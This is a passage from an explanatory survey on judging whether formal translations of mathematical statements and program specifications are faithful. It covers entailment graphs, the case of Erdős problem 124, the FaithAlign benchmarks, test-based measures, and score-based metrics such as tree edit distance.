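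The refuted conjecture, number 74, concerns coloring graphs, which are points joined by lines called edges, so that joined points always have different colors. It says that for any function f that grows to infinity, however slowly, some graph needs infinitely many colors, even though any part of it with n points needs only two after deleting at most f(n) edges from that part. GPT-6 Astra showed that for some such f, three colors are enough for every graph that meets this condition on its parts.

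Suppose a translator had mistakenly written "at least four colors" in place of "infinitely many". That statement is weaker, and the same argument refutes it, so the original conjecture would still have been refuted. If the model had instead proved the four-color version, the original question would have remained open. If the translator had added a condition on the graph, such as having no triangles, a refutation rather than a proof would have been inconclusive.

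Adamczewski and Bloom mention an example from an earlier agent run by Tsoukalas and colleagues. The agent settled problem 26 by refuting a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than refuting the original. Problem 741 was less clear-cut because the source didn't say which kind of "density" it meant. The agent refuted the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third is still open. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from an existing library. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed the other 18, which an autoformalization system had produced. When either a proof or a refutation would count as an answer, the only safe preparation is to check faithfulness in both directions.

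### Entailment graphs

When the use is known, a judge can look for the best candidate in one direction. Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), built a method for this. It needs no reference, only the source in English and a description of the *context*, meaning the background that helps to fix what the source means. The method works as follows:

1. An LLM writes a pool of candidate formulas.
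2. A solver, which is a program that decides whether formulas can be true together, groups equivalent candidates. It then draws an arrow from u to v whenever u implies v but v doesn't imply u. The result is an *entailment graph*, with the strongest candidates at the top and the weakest at the bottom.
3. For each arrow, the solver computes the two formulas that separate its ends. The *co-residual*, v ∧ ¬u, describes the cases that v allows and u excludes. The *residual*, v → u, is the weakest condition that turns v back into u when added to it.
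4. A downward search starts from the strongest candidates. It moves from u to v if every case in the co-residual still satisfies the source, given the context.
5. An upward search starts from the weakest candidates. It moves from v to u if the source, given the context, guarantees the residual.

For the arrow from the exact postcondition to the sorted-only one, the co-residual describes outputs that are in ascending order but don't have the same elements as the input. These outputs violate the source, so the downward search stops at the exact postcondition.

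Answering each local question also answers a larger one. Every case that v allows is either allowed by u or in the co-residual, so if u is sufficient, v is sufficient exactly when the co-residual is. In the strengthening direction, u is v together with the residual. If the source guarantees v, it therefore guarantees u exactly when it guarantees the residual.

The downward search returns the weakest candidates that are sufficient for the source, and the upward search returns the strongest ones that are necessary. Acar and Goldweber call these two sets *frontiers*. They join the sufficient candidates with "or" into a formula φ↓, and the necessary ones with "and" into φ↑. Any situation that fits the context then falls into one of three groups. If it satisfies φ↓, it satisfies the source. If it fails φ↑, it violates the source. The rest satisfy

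φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ context

which Acar and Goldweber call the *ambiguity residue*. If no situation satisfies the residue, the candidates pin the source down completely. If some do, the residue describes what somebody still has to decide, so a designer could turn it into a question for the user.

The solver can compare formulas with each other but not with an English sentence, so an LLM answers the questions in steps 4 and 5. Acar and Goldweber call this LLM *sound* if it accepts only implications that hold, and *complete* if it accepts every implication that holds. They proved, and checked in Lean, that if the LLM is sound, both frontiers are safe, however poor the pool is. Only wrongly accepting an implication can make a result unsafe. If the LLM wrongly rejects one, the search stops early and returns a candidate that is stricter than necessary going down, or less informative than possible going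 up.

### One policy in two contexts

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The pool has four candidates, which differ in what every request must have:

- **Certificate and token:** mutual TLS, in which client and server show each other certificates, and a signed token that authorizes payments.
- **Certificate and address:** mutual TLS, and a network address on an approved list.
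- **Certificate:** mutual TLS only.
- **Credential:** any valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate.

The first two are incomparable. Both imply the third, which implies the fourth.

In the first context, the service handles credit cards on an open network and must follow an industry standard that requires proof of authorization for payments. No list of approved addresses can cover all legitimate traffic, which rules out "certificate and address". The downward search can't drop the token, because the standard requires one. The upward search moves from "credential" to "certificate" and then to "certificate and token". Both searches end at "certificate and token", so the residue is empty and that formula is safe both to enforce and to rely on.

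In the second context, the rules require at least two independent layers of authentication but don't specify which. Either of the top two candidates is now sufficient, and neither search can single one out. The upward search stops at "certificate". The residue describes services where every request uses mutual TLS, at least one request lacks a token, and at least one comes from an address off the list. Acar and Goldweber use this to ask the policy's owner whether the second layer has to be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer will do.

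The request without a token and the one from an unlisted address may be different requests. The residue therefore also includes a service that protects some requests with a certificate and token, and all others with a certificate and approved address. Every request to that service has two layers, so the service clearly meets the policy. The residue describes what this pool of candidates leaves open, which can be more than the English leaves open. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge this and prove that adding candidates can only shrink the residue.

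One step in the second context is doubtful. The upward search accepts "certificate" as necessary because two layers supposedly imply at least one strong mechanism like mutual TLS. But a token and an approved address are also two layers and involve no certificate, so a customer who relied on certificates could be wrong. The graph can't catch such an error because it takes the answer to each local question as given.

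### The test on cloud-security rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the downward search on 64 English rules for setting up AWS services. In 44 cases all the candidate formulas were equivalent, which left 20 where the choice mattered. For each of those 20, an expert deployed correct and faulty configurations on AWS to see what the rule allows, then judged the selected formula.

The paper compares three other ways of selecting a formula. Majority vote takes a candidate from the largest group of equivalent ones. Universal self-consistency shows an LLM all the candidates and asks for the one most consistent with the rest. The third removes the graph and asks the same LLM whether each candidate, taken alone, implies the rule, then selects the weakest candidate that passes.

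| Method, 20 cases | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same LLM without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One rule requires all methods in a certain service to have logging enabled. Three of ten candidates required at least one method to exist and every method to have logging. Four others required only that if any methods exist, they have logging. That added premise weakens the formula, so a service with no methods passes, although the expert counted it as a violation. Majority vote wrongly chose the weaker version because more candidates had it. The downward search stopped at the stronger version, and the residue was exactly the disputed case of a service with no methods.

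The method made no unsafe selections in 20 cases, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a low failure rate. A method that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The two voting methods also didn't try to find a sufficient formula. A method can easily avoid unsafe selections by being too strict. In a larger test, joining all candidates with "and" never gave a formula weaker than the graph's choice. The 18 exact matches are therefore better evidence for the method than the absence of unsafe selections.

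Removing the graph is a closer comparison, because a perfect LLM would return the same frontier either way. Without the graph, the LLM contradicted itself in three cases by accepting a weaker candidate and rejecting a stronger one that implies it. The graph prevents this, and it also narrows the LLM's task to judging the difference between two formulas instead of the whole meaning of one. But the comparison slightly favors the graph, because Acar and Goldweber's program starts from the strongest candidates and assumes they are sufficient without checking this with the LLM. It therefore could not have rejected every candidate, as the version without the graph did six times.

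That assumption led to errors in the larger test, which added altered versions of the rules and gave the LLM no background information. The test included 152 statements with non-equivalent candidates. An LLM flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspicious, and Acar and Goldweber inspected those by hand. In ten of them, no candidate in the pool was sufficient, and the program returned one that was too weak instead of reporting that none was sufficient. The other three were errors by the LLM during the search. Acar and Goldweber count the ten as abstentions and give a safety rate of at least 98.0%. If the ten are counted as errors, because the program did return a formula for each, the rate is 91.4%. Even that could be too high, because nobody inspected the selections that the LLM hadn't flagged.

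The three search errors were weakenings that looked reasonable. Two concerned an encryption setting that must be "ENABLED". The chosen formulas also accepted lowercase "enabled", which doesn't turn encryption on. In the third, a rule about code settings ended with "Node.js and Python only". The LLM treated this as a limit on where the rule applies, so the formula accepted a Java setup that can't be deployed.

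### Whether the local judgments are sound

The proof of safety assumes that the LLM is sound. In the 20 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the candidates and answered the local questions. It answered each question five times, and the search moved on only if a majority of the answers were yes. All five answers agreed on 86% of the questions. This agreement shows that the model is consistent but doesn't establish that it is sound, because it could misread a rule the same way every time.

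Acar and Goldweber therefore tested soundness separately. They treated the expert's formula as the true meaning of each rule, translated part of the context into logic, and had the solver recheck the implications that the LLM had accepted. Of 30 accepted implications, 22 held and one was wrong. The solver couldn't decide the other seven because the necessary facts existed only in English. The wrong one came from a rule about functions that use encryption keys. The LLM had considered one function at a time and missed a configuration in which a second function broke the rule. This error didn't affect the final selection.

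The result is 22 out of 23 if we leave out the seven undecided implications, and 22 out of 30 if all seven were wrong. Only eight of the 30 came from the upward search, so there is even less evidence that its results are safe to rely on. The test also assumes that the expert's formula is faithful, which no solver can check.

Acar and Goldweber's method doesn't yet cover specifications with both a precondition and a postcondition, which they leave to future work. Searching for the best precondition and the best postcondition separately isn't sound, because how much a postcondition requires depends on which inputs the precondition permits. Combining a weak precondition with a strong postcondition can also produce a specification that no program can meet. Their graph could therefore order the postconditions of the sorting candidates but not handle the no-duplicates precondition.

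### Measuring direction with tests

For program specifications there is a cheaper way to find the direction of an error, using examples of correct and incorrect behavior. It also uses the words "sound" and "complete", but about the specification instead of the judge. In Lahiri's definition, a specification is *sound* if it doesn't reject correct behavior and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behavior. Both are measured on a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output:

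- The specification is sound on the tests if it accepts every correct output.
- Its completeness is the share of altered versions of these outputs that it rejects.

A failure of soundness means that the specification requires something the source doesn't. A failure of completeness means that it leaves out something the source requires. The eight checks from the sorting example contain three correct outputs and five wrong ones, so they can be divided in this way:

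| Candidate | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Stable | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorted-only | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| No-duplicates | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The two columns show that the stable candidate is too strong and the last two are too weak, which a single total would hide. The columns don't distinguish a missing requirement from an added premise, since the sorted-only and no-duplicates candidates have the same results.

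The tests contain only inputs and outputs, so nobody needs to write the program first. A specification that uses "for all" or "there exists" often can't be run like ordinary code, so Lahiri and colleagues developed symbolic methods for evaluating it on each test. In a set of specifications labeled by experts, these methods found three with the wrong label and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors, all of which the human reviewers had missed. A later system, Auto-Verus, used the two measures to filter AI-written specifications and proofs for its training data. Lahiri reports that its proof accuracy was 3.6 times that of GPT-4o given no examples, though the filter was only one part of the system.

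Both measures depend on the tests. A specification that passes a few tests may still reject correct behavior on another input, and completeness means little unless the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people or AI systems make. An altered output may also happen to be correct. If a test's output is [3b, 5a, 5c], swapping the two equal items gives [3b, 5c, 5a], which the source allows. The exact candidate accepts this output and its completeness score drops, while the stable candidate rejects it and gets a full completeness score. If the tests list only the first output as correct, the stable candidate also counts as sound, so it scores better than the exact candidate, which is the faithful one.

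## Hidden assumptions and cases that cannot be decided

A test that accepts only [3b, 5a, 5c] relies on an assumption the source never states. People call this a hidden assumption, but they also use that term for a premise the candidate adds, a premise it drops, or a convention the source leaves unsaid, though these need different remedies.

### Where an assumption can hide

Suppose the source is "every natural number n except 1 has a prime factor no larger than n". For example, 12 has the prime factor 2, and any prime is its own prime factor.

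A candidate translation may weaken the statement by adding a premise, such as "odd" in "every odd natural number except 1 has a prime factor no larger than itself".

A candidate may also drop a premise. Without "except 1", the statement covers 1, which has no prime factors, so it becomes false. A prover can often expose this mistake by refuting the statement. A missing condition is harder to notice when it describes something that the statement claims to exist. "Some prime above 100 ends in 7" is still true without "above 100", and it is easier to prove.

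The source doesn't specify whether 0 is a natural number, which is a matter of convention. If 0 counts, the source is false, because no prime is less than or equal to 0, so its author almost certainly started at 1. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a careful translator writes "n ≥ 2" where the source has "except 1". The candidate needs this condition to be faithful, even though it looks like an added premise.

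A judge's verdict can depend on an assumption that appears in neither text. One judge takes the natural numbers to include 0 and fails the candidate with "n ≥ 2" for leaving 0 out. Another judge starts them at 1 and passes it. Both have read the candidate correctly. Someone who sees only the verdict "unfaithful" can't tell whether to repair the candidate or correct the judge.

### Premises that contradict each other

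To exclude 1, a translator could write that n is less than 1 or greater than 1. If the translator writes "and" instead of "or", no number satisfies the premise. The statement is then *vacuously true*. It can't fail because it applies to no number. Lean will accept proofs both that every such n has a prime factor and that every such n has none.

An added premise weakens a specification the most when the resulting precondition permits no input, because every program then meets the specification.

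A checker can look for this defect without reading the source, by trying to derive a contradiction from the premises. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, some systems that produce training data for theorem provers already use this test to filter out statements. Failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that the premises are consistent, but finding one example that satisfies them does. The number 6 satisfies "except 1", so the original statement isn't vacuous. This check is easy to pass, since a candidate that covers only n = 6 would pass too.

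### Erdős problem 124

Sometimes the source itself may have lost a premise. Problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems starts with a choice of several different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

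The answer depends on which powers are available. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its library of formalized conjectures, gives two versions:

- In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li exclude the power d⁰ = 1. They allow only powers from dᵏ upward, for any chosen k of at least 1. They also require that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases, because powers of even bases, for example, can only add up to even numbers.
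- In 1997, a version by Erdős alone appeared that allows the power 1 and has no condition on common factors.

The 1997 version has a short proof. Let x be any of the available powers. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the smaller powers therefore total at least x − 1. If they can make every number up to their total, adding x extends that range without leaving a gap. Starting from the 1s and repeating this step reaches every whole number.

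Without the 1s, the total can fall short of x − 1, and the argument fails. The bases 3, 4 and 7 then cannot make 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on the problem. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof of the easier version and formalized it in Lean. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and that the version without it follows from a known result. Alexeev concluded that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

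Mathematicians discussed the result in Nguyễn's (2025) thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the Lean statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof and formalization were correct for a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source, but that Erdős had posed a harder one in the original paper.

So the translation was faithful to the 1997 text but not to the 1996 text. It is weaker than the 1996 version in that it lets the sums use 1s, and stronger in that it also covers bases with a common factor, such as the even numbers from 4 to 16.

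It is much less clear whether the translation was faithful to what Erdős intended. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it in 1997, but called this "pure speculation". If the four authors had known the easy argument in 1996, they would probably have mentioned it in their paper. Bloom took its absence as weak evidence that they had overlooked it, in which case Erdős could have meant the 1997 question exactly as he wrote it. The surviving evidence supports both answers, so a verdict on this translation means little unless the judge also states what the translation was compared with.

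### Correct answers to unintended questions

Problem 124 is one of many such cases. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Mathematicians could grade 200 of the answers as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 addressed the intended problem. The other 50 were valid under readings that missed what Erdős meant and often made the problem trivial. The graders marked another 12 answers as ambiguous.

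Most of these misreadings came from unstated conventions. Bloom's website explains how it uses technical terms, but Aletheia hadn't received those explanations. It had to guess, for example, which of two standard meanings "convolution" had. Feng and colleagues point out that formal proof would not have helped. The figure of 50 out of 63 is a poor estimate of how often problem statements are ambiguous, because a misreading that makes a problem easy also makes the agent more likely to solve it.

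Problem 75 asks for a graph that needs uncountably many colors even though every finite part contains a large set of points with no edges between them. Experts believe Erdős also meant to limit how many points the whole graph may have, but his paper left out that limit, and the website copied the problem accurately from the paper. Aletheia's solution answered the question as written, but its graph had too many points to meet the missing limit.

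Someone therefore has to choose a version of the problem before anyone can judge a translation. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each unclear problem for the website. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the question that best captured a problem's "spirit", which was usually the hardest one. This choice is also a judge's assumption, but they state it openly, so others can disagree with it.

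### One exercise in two benchmarks

Ordinary textbooks also use conventions that a translation can miss. Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* uses the letter **F** for either the real or the complex numbers. One exercise concerns a vector space V over **F** but doesn't repeat this definition, which comes much earlier in the book. The exercise's reference translation in ProofNet covers only complex vector spaces. Experts who later prepared a corrected collection, ProofNet-Verified, judged this translation unfaithful and replaced it with one that covers both cases.

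Whether a vector space is real or complex can change whether a statement about it is true. Every linear map from a complex vector space of finite, nonzero dimension to itself has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the map only multiplies by a number. This can fail on a real space. For example, a quarter turn of the real plane leaves every nonzero vector perpendicular to its original direction.

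Someone who reads only the exercise and the Lean code can't tell that the translation is too narrow, because the evidence is elsewhere in the book. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* uses this example to argue that judging faithfulness requires the surrounding text, and it introduces FaithAlign, a collection of test items that includes that text.

### Links between phrases

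Each FaithAlign item contains the source statement and the Lean candidate, with the definitions that each depends on. If the source text still leaves a convention open, the item states an assumption that settles it. The judge then works in two steps:

1. **Align.** Link each phrase on the informal side with the Lean code that corresponds to it. One end of a link may be empty. A premise that the candidate dropped has no Lean counterpart, and a premise that it added has no counterpart in the source.
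2. **Label.** Mark each link faithful or unfaithful. If the judge doesn't have the context, a link may also be *undecidable*, which means that reasonable readings of the phrase lead to different labels.

The whole item is unfaithful if any of its links is labeled unfaithful, undecidable if none is unfaithful but at least one is undecidable, and faithful otherwise. A remark that only explains the theorem needs no Lean code, so a link with an empty end isn't always a defect.

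In Axler's exercise, the sentence that defines **F** has an unfaithful link to the Lean code that makes V a complex vector space. The link for the notation for linear maps on V is faithful. These labels show a user which part of the code to repair.

"Undecidable" here means that the judge has too little information about what the source means. This differs from its use in logic, where it can describe a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

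Context can change the verdicts on the sorting candidates. The verdicts so far were based on the assumption that the list holds a shop's orders, where two prices can be equal. The program might instead sort customers by customer number, with no two customers sharing a number.

| Candidate | Orders by price | Customers by number | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
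| Sorted-only | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Stable | Unfaithful | Faithful | Undecidable |
| No-duplicates | Unfaithful | Faithful | Undecidable |

Customer numbers have no ties, so the stable candidate's extra condition has no effect. The no-duplicates precondition only states what is already true of the list. The sorted-only candidate is unfaithful in both contexts, so a judge can reject it without knowing what the list contains.

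### Finding every defect

FaithAlign has 460 items, 164 faithful and 296 unfaithful. Four experts in Lean and mathematics annotated them over about eight person-months, and a second annotator reviewed every item. The annotators recorded 4,982 links, 750 of them unfaithful. About a quarter of all links involve the context or a stated assumption.

The main measure is *defect F1*. It combines the share of a model's reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that it reports, and it gives partial credit when the model selects roughly the right text. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of unfaithful items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

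But when the verdict rule turned its links into whole-item verdicts, GPT-6 Astra averaged 93.1% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful items. Both results are possible because a single defect is enough to fail an item. On items with exactly two defects, the model found only one in 68% of cases. If it had found each defect independently at the same rate, that figure would have been 48%. The model may stop checking after finding one defect, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Such a judge is good enough for deciding whether to reject a translation, but repairing the defect it reports will often leave the translation unfaithful.

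Defects that depend on context were especially hard to find. GPT-6 Astra made no matching link for 68.6% of them, even though it had the relevant passages. The scoring somewhat understates the models' performance, because a model that covers several phrases with one broad link gets credit for at most one phrase. Such merging accounts for about a third of the links the models missed.

### When the context is missing

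A companion set, FaithAlign-Gap, tests whether a model can detect missing information. Its 146 items omit the informal context and assumptions. The correct verdict is now "undecidable" for 85 of them, while 12 are still clearly faithful and 49 are still clearly unfaithful. The instructions explain the "undecidable" label but don't identify which items need it.

GPT-6 Astra, again the best model, recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable items. It called 46.3% of them unfaithful and 25.5% faithful.

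To find out why, the annotators gave each of the 85 items a second context that reverses the original verdict. GPT-6 Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. For 52 items, it was right about both versions in all three runs, which shows that it could apply either convention. Yet without the context, it gave a definite verdict on these items every time, even though the verdict depends on which convention is chosen.

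GPT-6 Astra also chose poorly. With their original context, 72 of the 85 items are faithful and 13 are unfaithful. The model judged about 39 unfaithful in an average run, so at least 26 of those verdicts rejected a translation that the textbook supports.

These results depend on which readings count as reasonable. For 31 of the 85 items, the annotators did not consider the version with the reversed context meaningful enough to include in FaithAlign as a separate item. A mathematician might dismiss some of those alternative readings, in which case a definite verdict would be correct. The scoring is also strict, because a model that marks the ambiguous phrase as undecidable still fails the item if it wrongly reports a defect elsewhere.

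### The case for a third verdict

A judge who can only answer "faithful" or "unfaithful" has to settle any convention left open without telling the user. If the judge can also answer "undecidable" and quote the phrase that caused it, the user can clarify that phrase, much as the ambiguity residue allows for a security policy. The results on FaithAlign-Gap suggest that this clarification would help, since GPT-6 Astra was nearly always right once it had the context.

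But a third verdict also lets judges avoid hard cases. Almost any sentence has a second reading if one looks hard enough, and a judge that always answers "undecidable" never approves a bad translation or rejects a good one. On FaithAlign-Gap, such a judge would label all 85 undecidable items correctly and get 58% of the 146 verdicts right. Its errors would appear only on the 61 items with a definite answer. A judge could also use the label for a long Lean statement that it can't follow, even if the source is clear.

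The objection is a good reason to make judges justify the label by naming the ambiguous phrase and giving two plausible readings of it, one that makes the candidate faithful and one that makes it unfaithful. For the prime-factor candidate, the phrase is "natural number" and the readings are counting from 0 and counting from 1. A judge that can't supply both readings should give a definite verdict or admit that it doesn't know. People can still disagree about whether a reading is plausible, but they can see which reading is in dispute.

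Some ambiguities don't need to be resolved. For example, a proof that covers both real and complex vector spaces is safe to use whichever the author meant. Others can no longer be resolved by asking the author. Erdős died in 1996, before the easier version of problem 124 appeared in print. Google DeepMind now lists the two versions as separate theorems, crediting the solution of the easier one to Alexeev and Aristotle and the harder conjecture to the 1996 paper's four authors.

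## One score for the whole translation

Even a judge who can answer "undecidable" gives the verdict "unfaithful" both to a translation with one small mistake and to one that states a different theorem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *ASSESS* that a slightly wrong, easily fixed translation is worth much more than a completely wrong one. Mohammad and Sheikh similarly call pass/fail verdicts brittle, because failing one test in fifty differs from failing twenty. Both papers replace the verdict with a score between 0 and 1.

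The case for such a number needs three premises:

1. Some unfaithful candidates are better than others.
2. Any two candidates can be compared: one is better, or they are equally good.
3. The gaps between candidates have sizes that numbers can represent.

The first premise is hard to deny. In one word problem from the data for *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, 239 + 174 + 83 marbles are put into piles of ten, and the task is to find how many are left over. The machine translation has the right sum but also declares three variables that it never uses. Expert judges marked it wrong, but it is still better than a translation that adds up the wrong numbers. Similarly, the sorted-only candidate is better than a specification that accepts any output, because that specification accepts all the same wrong outputs and unsorted lists as well.

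### Comparing a strengthening with a weakening

That last comparison is easy because one candidate's errors include all of the other's. A specification's errors are the correct outputs it rejects and the wrong outputs it accepts. If specification B has all of A's errors and some others, A is better no matter how serious each error is. This rule gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked.

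The stable and sorted-only candidates are such a pair. For the input [5a, 3b, 5c], the stable candidate wrongly rejects the output [3b, 5c, 5a], which the sorted-only candidate accepts. The sorted-only candidate wrongly accepts the empty list, which the stable candidate rejects.

Counting errors would break the tie. On this input, the stable candidate makes one error, while the sorted-only candidate accepts infinitely many wrong lists. Counting would therefore rank the stable candidate higher for every user, even though other code can safely rely only on the sorted-only candidate. No single ranking suits both a team that enforces the specification and a team that relies on it.

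People can compare different kinds of error by putting a price on each. A shop owner, for example, could price a misplaced tie and a lost order, then rank every candidate by expected cost. That works for one shop and one use, but the resulting number measures the cost to that shop, so another user can't read it as the faithfulness of the translation.

### The size of the gaps

The third premise depends on what kind of scale the numbers form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers give only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. On an *interval* scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so one may change only the unit and the zero point, as in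 converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The levels on Lee and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale are ordered, but their descriptions don't specify how far a 3 is from a 5. Which system has the higher average can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one system's three translations score 5, 5 and 0, and another's score 3, 3 and 3. The first system has the higher mean, 3.3 against 3. If level 3 were renumbered as 4 and level 4 as 4.5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the second system would have the higher mean, 4 against 3.3. The first system has the higher median under both numberings, 5 against 3 and then 5 against 4, but the median doesn't reflect its worthless third translation.

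Stevens didn't want to ban averaging ordinal scores, which often gives useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that leaderboards which treat ordinal scores as interval data get some comparisons systematically backwards, and that collecting more data can't correct this. It proposes a statistical model that estimates the spacing of the levels from the scores themselves, along with each item's difficulty and each judge's severity. This improves comparisons between systems, but the estimated spacing describes how judges use the levels and doesn't measure how much meaning a translation has lost.

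A stronger claim would require an operation that corresponds to addition, as Hand (1996) explains in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*. We can add lengths because putting two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Nobody has a comparable operation for translation errors that would show that a missing condition and an extra one together equal some third error. Hand also describes a more relaxed view, *operational* measurement, in which a number only has to be useful for prediction. A score could then predict, for example, how many minutes an expert will need to repair a translation.

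Repair time in minutes is an interval scale, and it would define "easy to fix" exactly. But an error that takes little time to fix can have serious consequences if it is missed. For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification that the empty list satisfied, and correcting it only required changing "if" to "if and only if".

### Closeness to the truth

Since the 1960s, philosophers have worked on the related problem of how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets, which is eight. "Nine" is false but seems much closer to the truth than "nine billion".

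Karl Popper proposed the first definition of closeness to the truth. It divides everything a theory implies into true consequences and false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and more, without any new false ones, or if A has only some of B's false consequences, without losing any true ones.

In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short proof in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let A and B both be false, and let f be a false consequence of A.

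- Suppose A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Then A also implies "*a* and f", which is false. B doesn't imply it, since B would then imply *a*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
- Suppose B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The sentence "if f then g" is true, because f is false, and B implies it, because B implies g. A doesn't imply it, since together with f it would give g. So A lacks a true consequence that B has.

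Every gain therefore brings a loss with it, and neither theory ever comes out ahead.

The theorem assumes that the truth settles every question. A source text rarely does, so the second half of the proof doesn't always apply to translations, but the first half applies to any translation that goes beyond its source. Suppose a specification requires ascending order and keeps ties in their original sequence, which the source doesn't ask for, but omits the source's requirement that the elements stay the same. Adding the missing requirement is plainly a repair, but the repaired specification now implies "the elements are the same and ties keep their sequence", which the source doesn't support and the old specification didn't imply. A judge who counted consequences in Popper's way would count that as new damage.

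One later proposal avoids Popper's result by counting only true consequences, but then adding new claims to a false theory always improves its score, so "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" scores better than "there are nine planets". Another proposal counts only relevant consequences, for example those equivalent to basic claims, or their negations, joined by "or". This restores many sensible comparisons, but someone has to decide which claims are basic.

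A third approach measures how alike two situations are. Suppose that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" then has one error and "cold, dry and still" has three, so the first is closer. A less specific statement, such as "cold and dry", covers two situations, one with two errors and one with three, and there are several ways to combine them:

- The average distance is 2.5. That puts "cold and dry" closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", which is at 3.
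- Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure takes the mean of the smallest distance and the sum of all the distances. This gives 3.5 for "cold and dry", so "cold, dry and still", again at 3, is now the closer one.

The two measures disagree about whether a false statement gets better when one adds another false claim to it.

Miller raised a further objection, that the count of errors depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The new words can describe every situation that the old ones can, but they reverse the ranking:

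| Statement | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Defenders of the approach can answer that "rainy" names a real feature of the world and "Minnesotan" doesn't. This is plausible for weather but helps less with specifications. "The same elements" can count as one condition or as two (nothing is lost, and nothing is added). The sorted-only candidate therefore meets either one of two conditions or one of three, and neither way of dividing the source is more natural.

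### Distance between formula trees

Some scores take their features from the notation itself. An *operator tree* represents a formula with its operators as branching points and its variables and constants as leaves. The *tree edit distance* d between two trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Dividing by the size of the larger tree gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

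similarity = 1 − d / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The formula x + y has three nodes. Turning it into y + x takes two changes, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Turning it into x − y takes one change, so the similarity is 0.67. So x − y scores twice as high as y + x, even though only y + x has the same meaning as the original. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* permits more kinds of change, such as renaming variables, but acknowledges a "semantic naivety" about pairs such as x + y and y + x.

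Dai and colleagues found an extreme case in an exercise about an infinite product of intervals. The reference and the candidate use the same function type, but one writes it with an arrow and the other with "for all", which the arrow abbreviates in Lean. The trees differ at that point, and the similarity is 0.143.

They also measured how well a score predicts equivalence, taking the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7 as correct. Of the textbook translations that scored at least 0.5, 95% were equivalent to their references, but only 51% of all the equivalent ones scored that high. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 changed these figures to 98% and 21%. A high similarity score is therefore good evidence that a translation is right, but many correct translations score low because they are written differently from the reference.

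Liu, Zhu and colleagues try to remove such differences before counting. Their program puts an equals sign between the two statements and uses Lean to simplify the equation, prioritizing steps that make the trees more alike. If Lean proves the equation, the distance is 0, so x + y and y + x now count as identical. But Lean can prove that any two true propositions are equal, so a strong enough search with unrestricted steps would again put Fermat's Last Theorem at distance 0 from 1 + 1 = 2. The program's search is limited, so this doesn't happen often.

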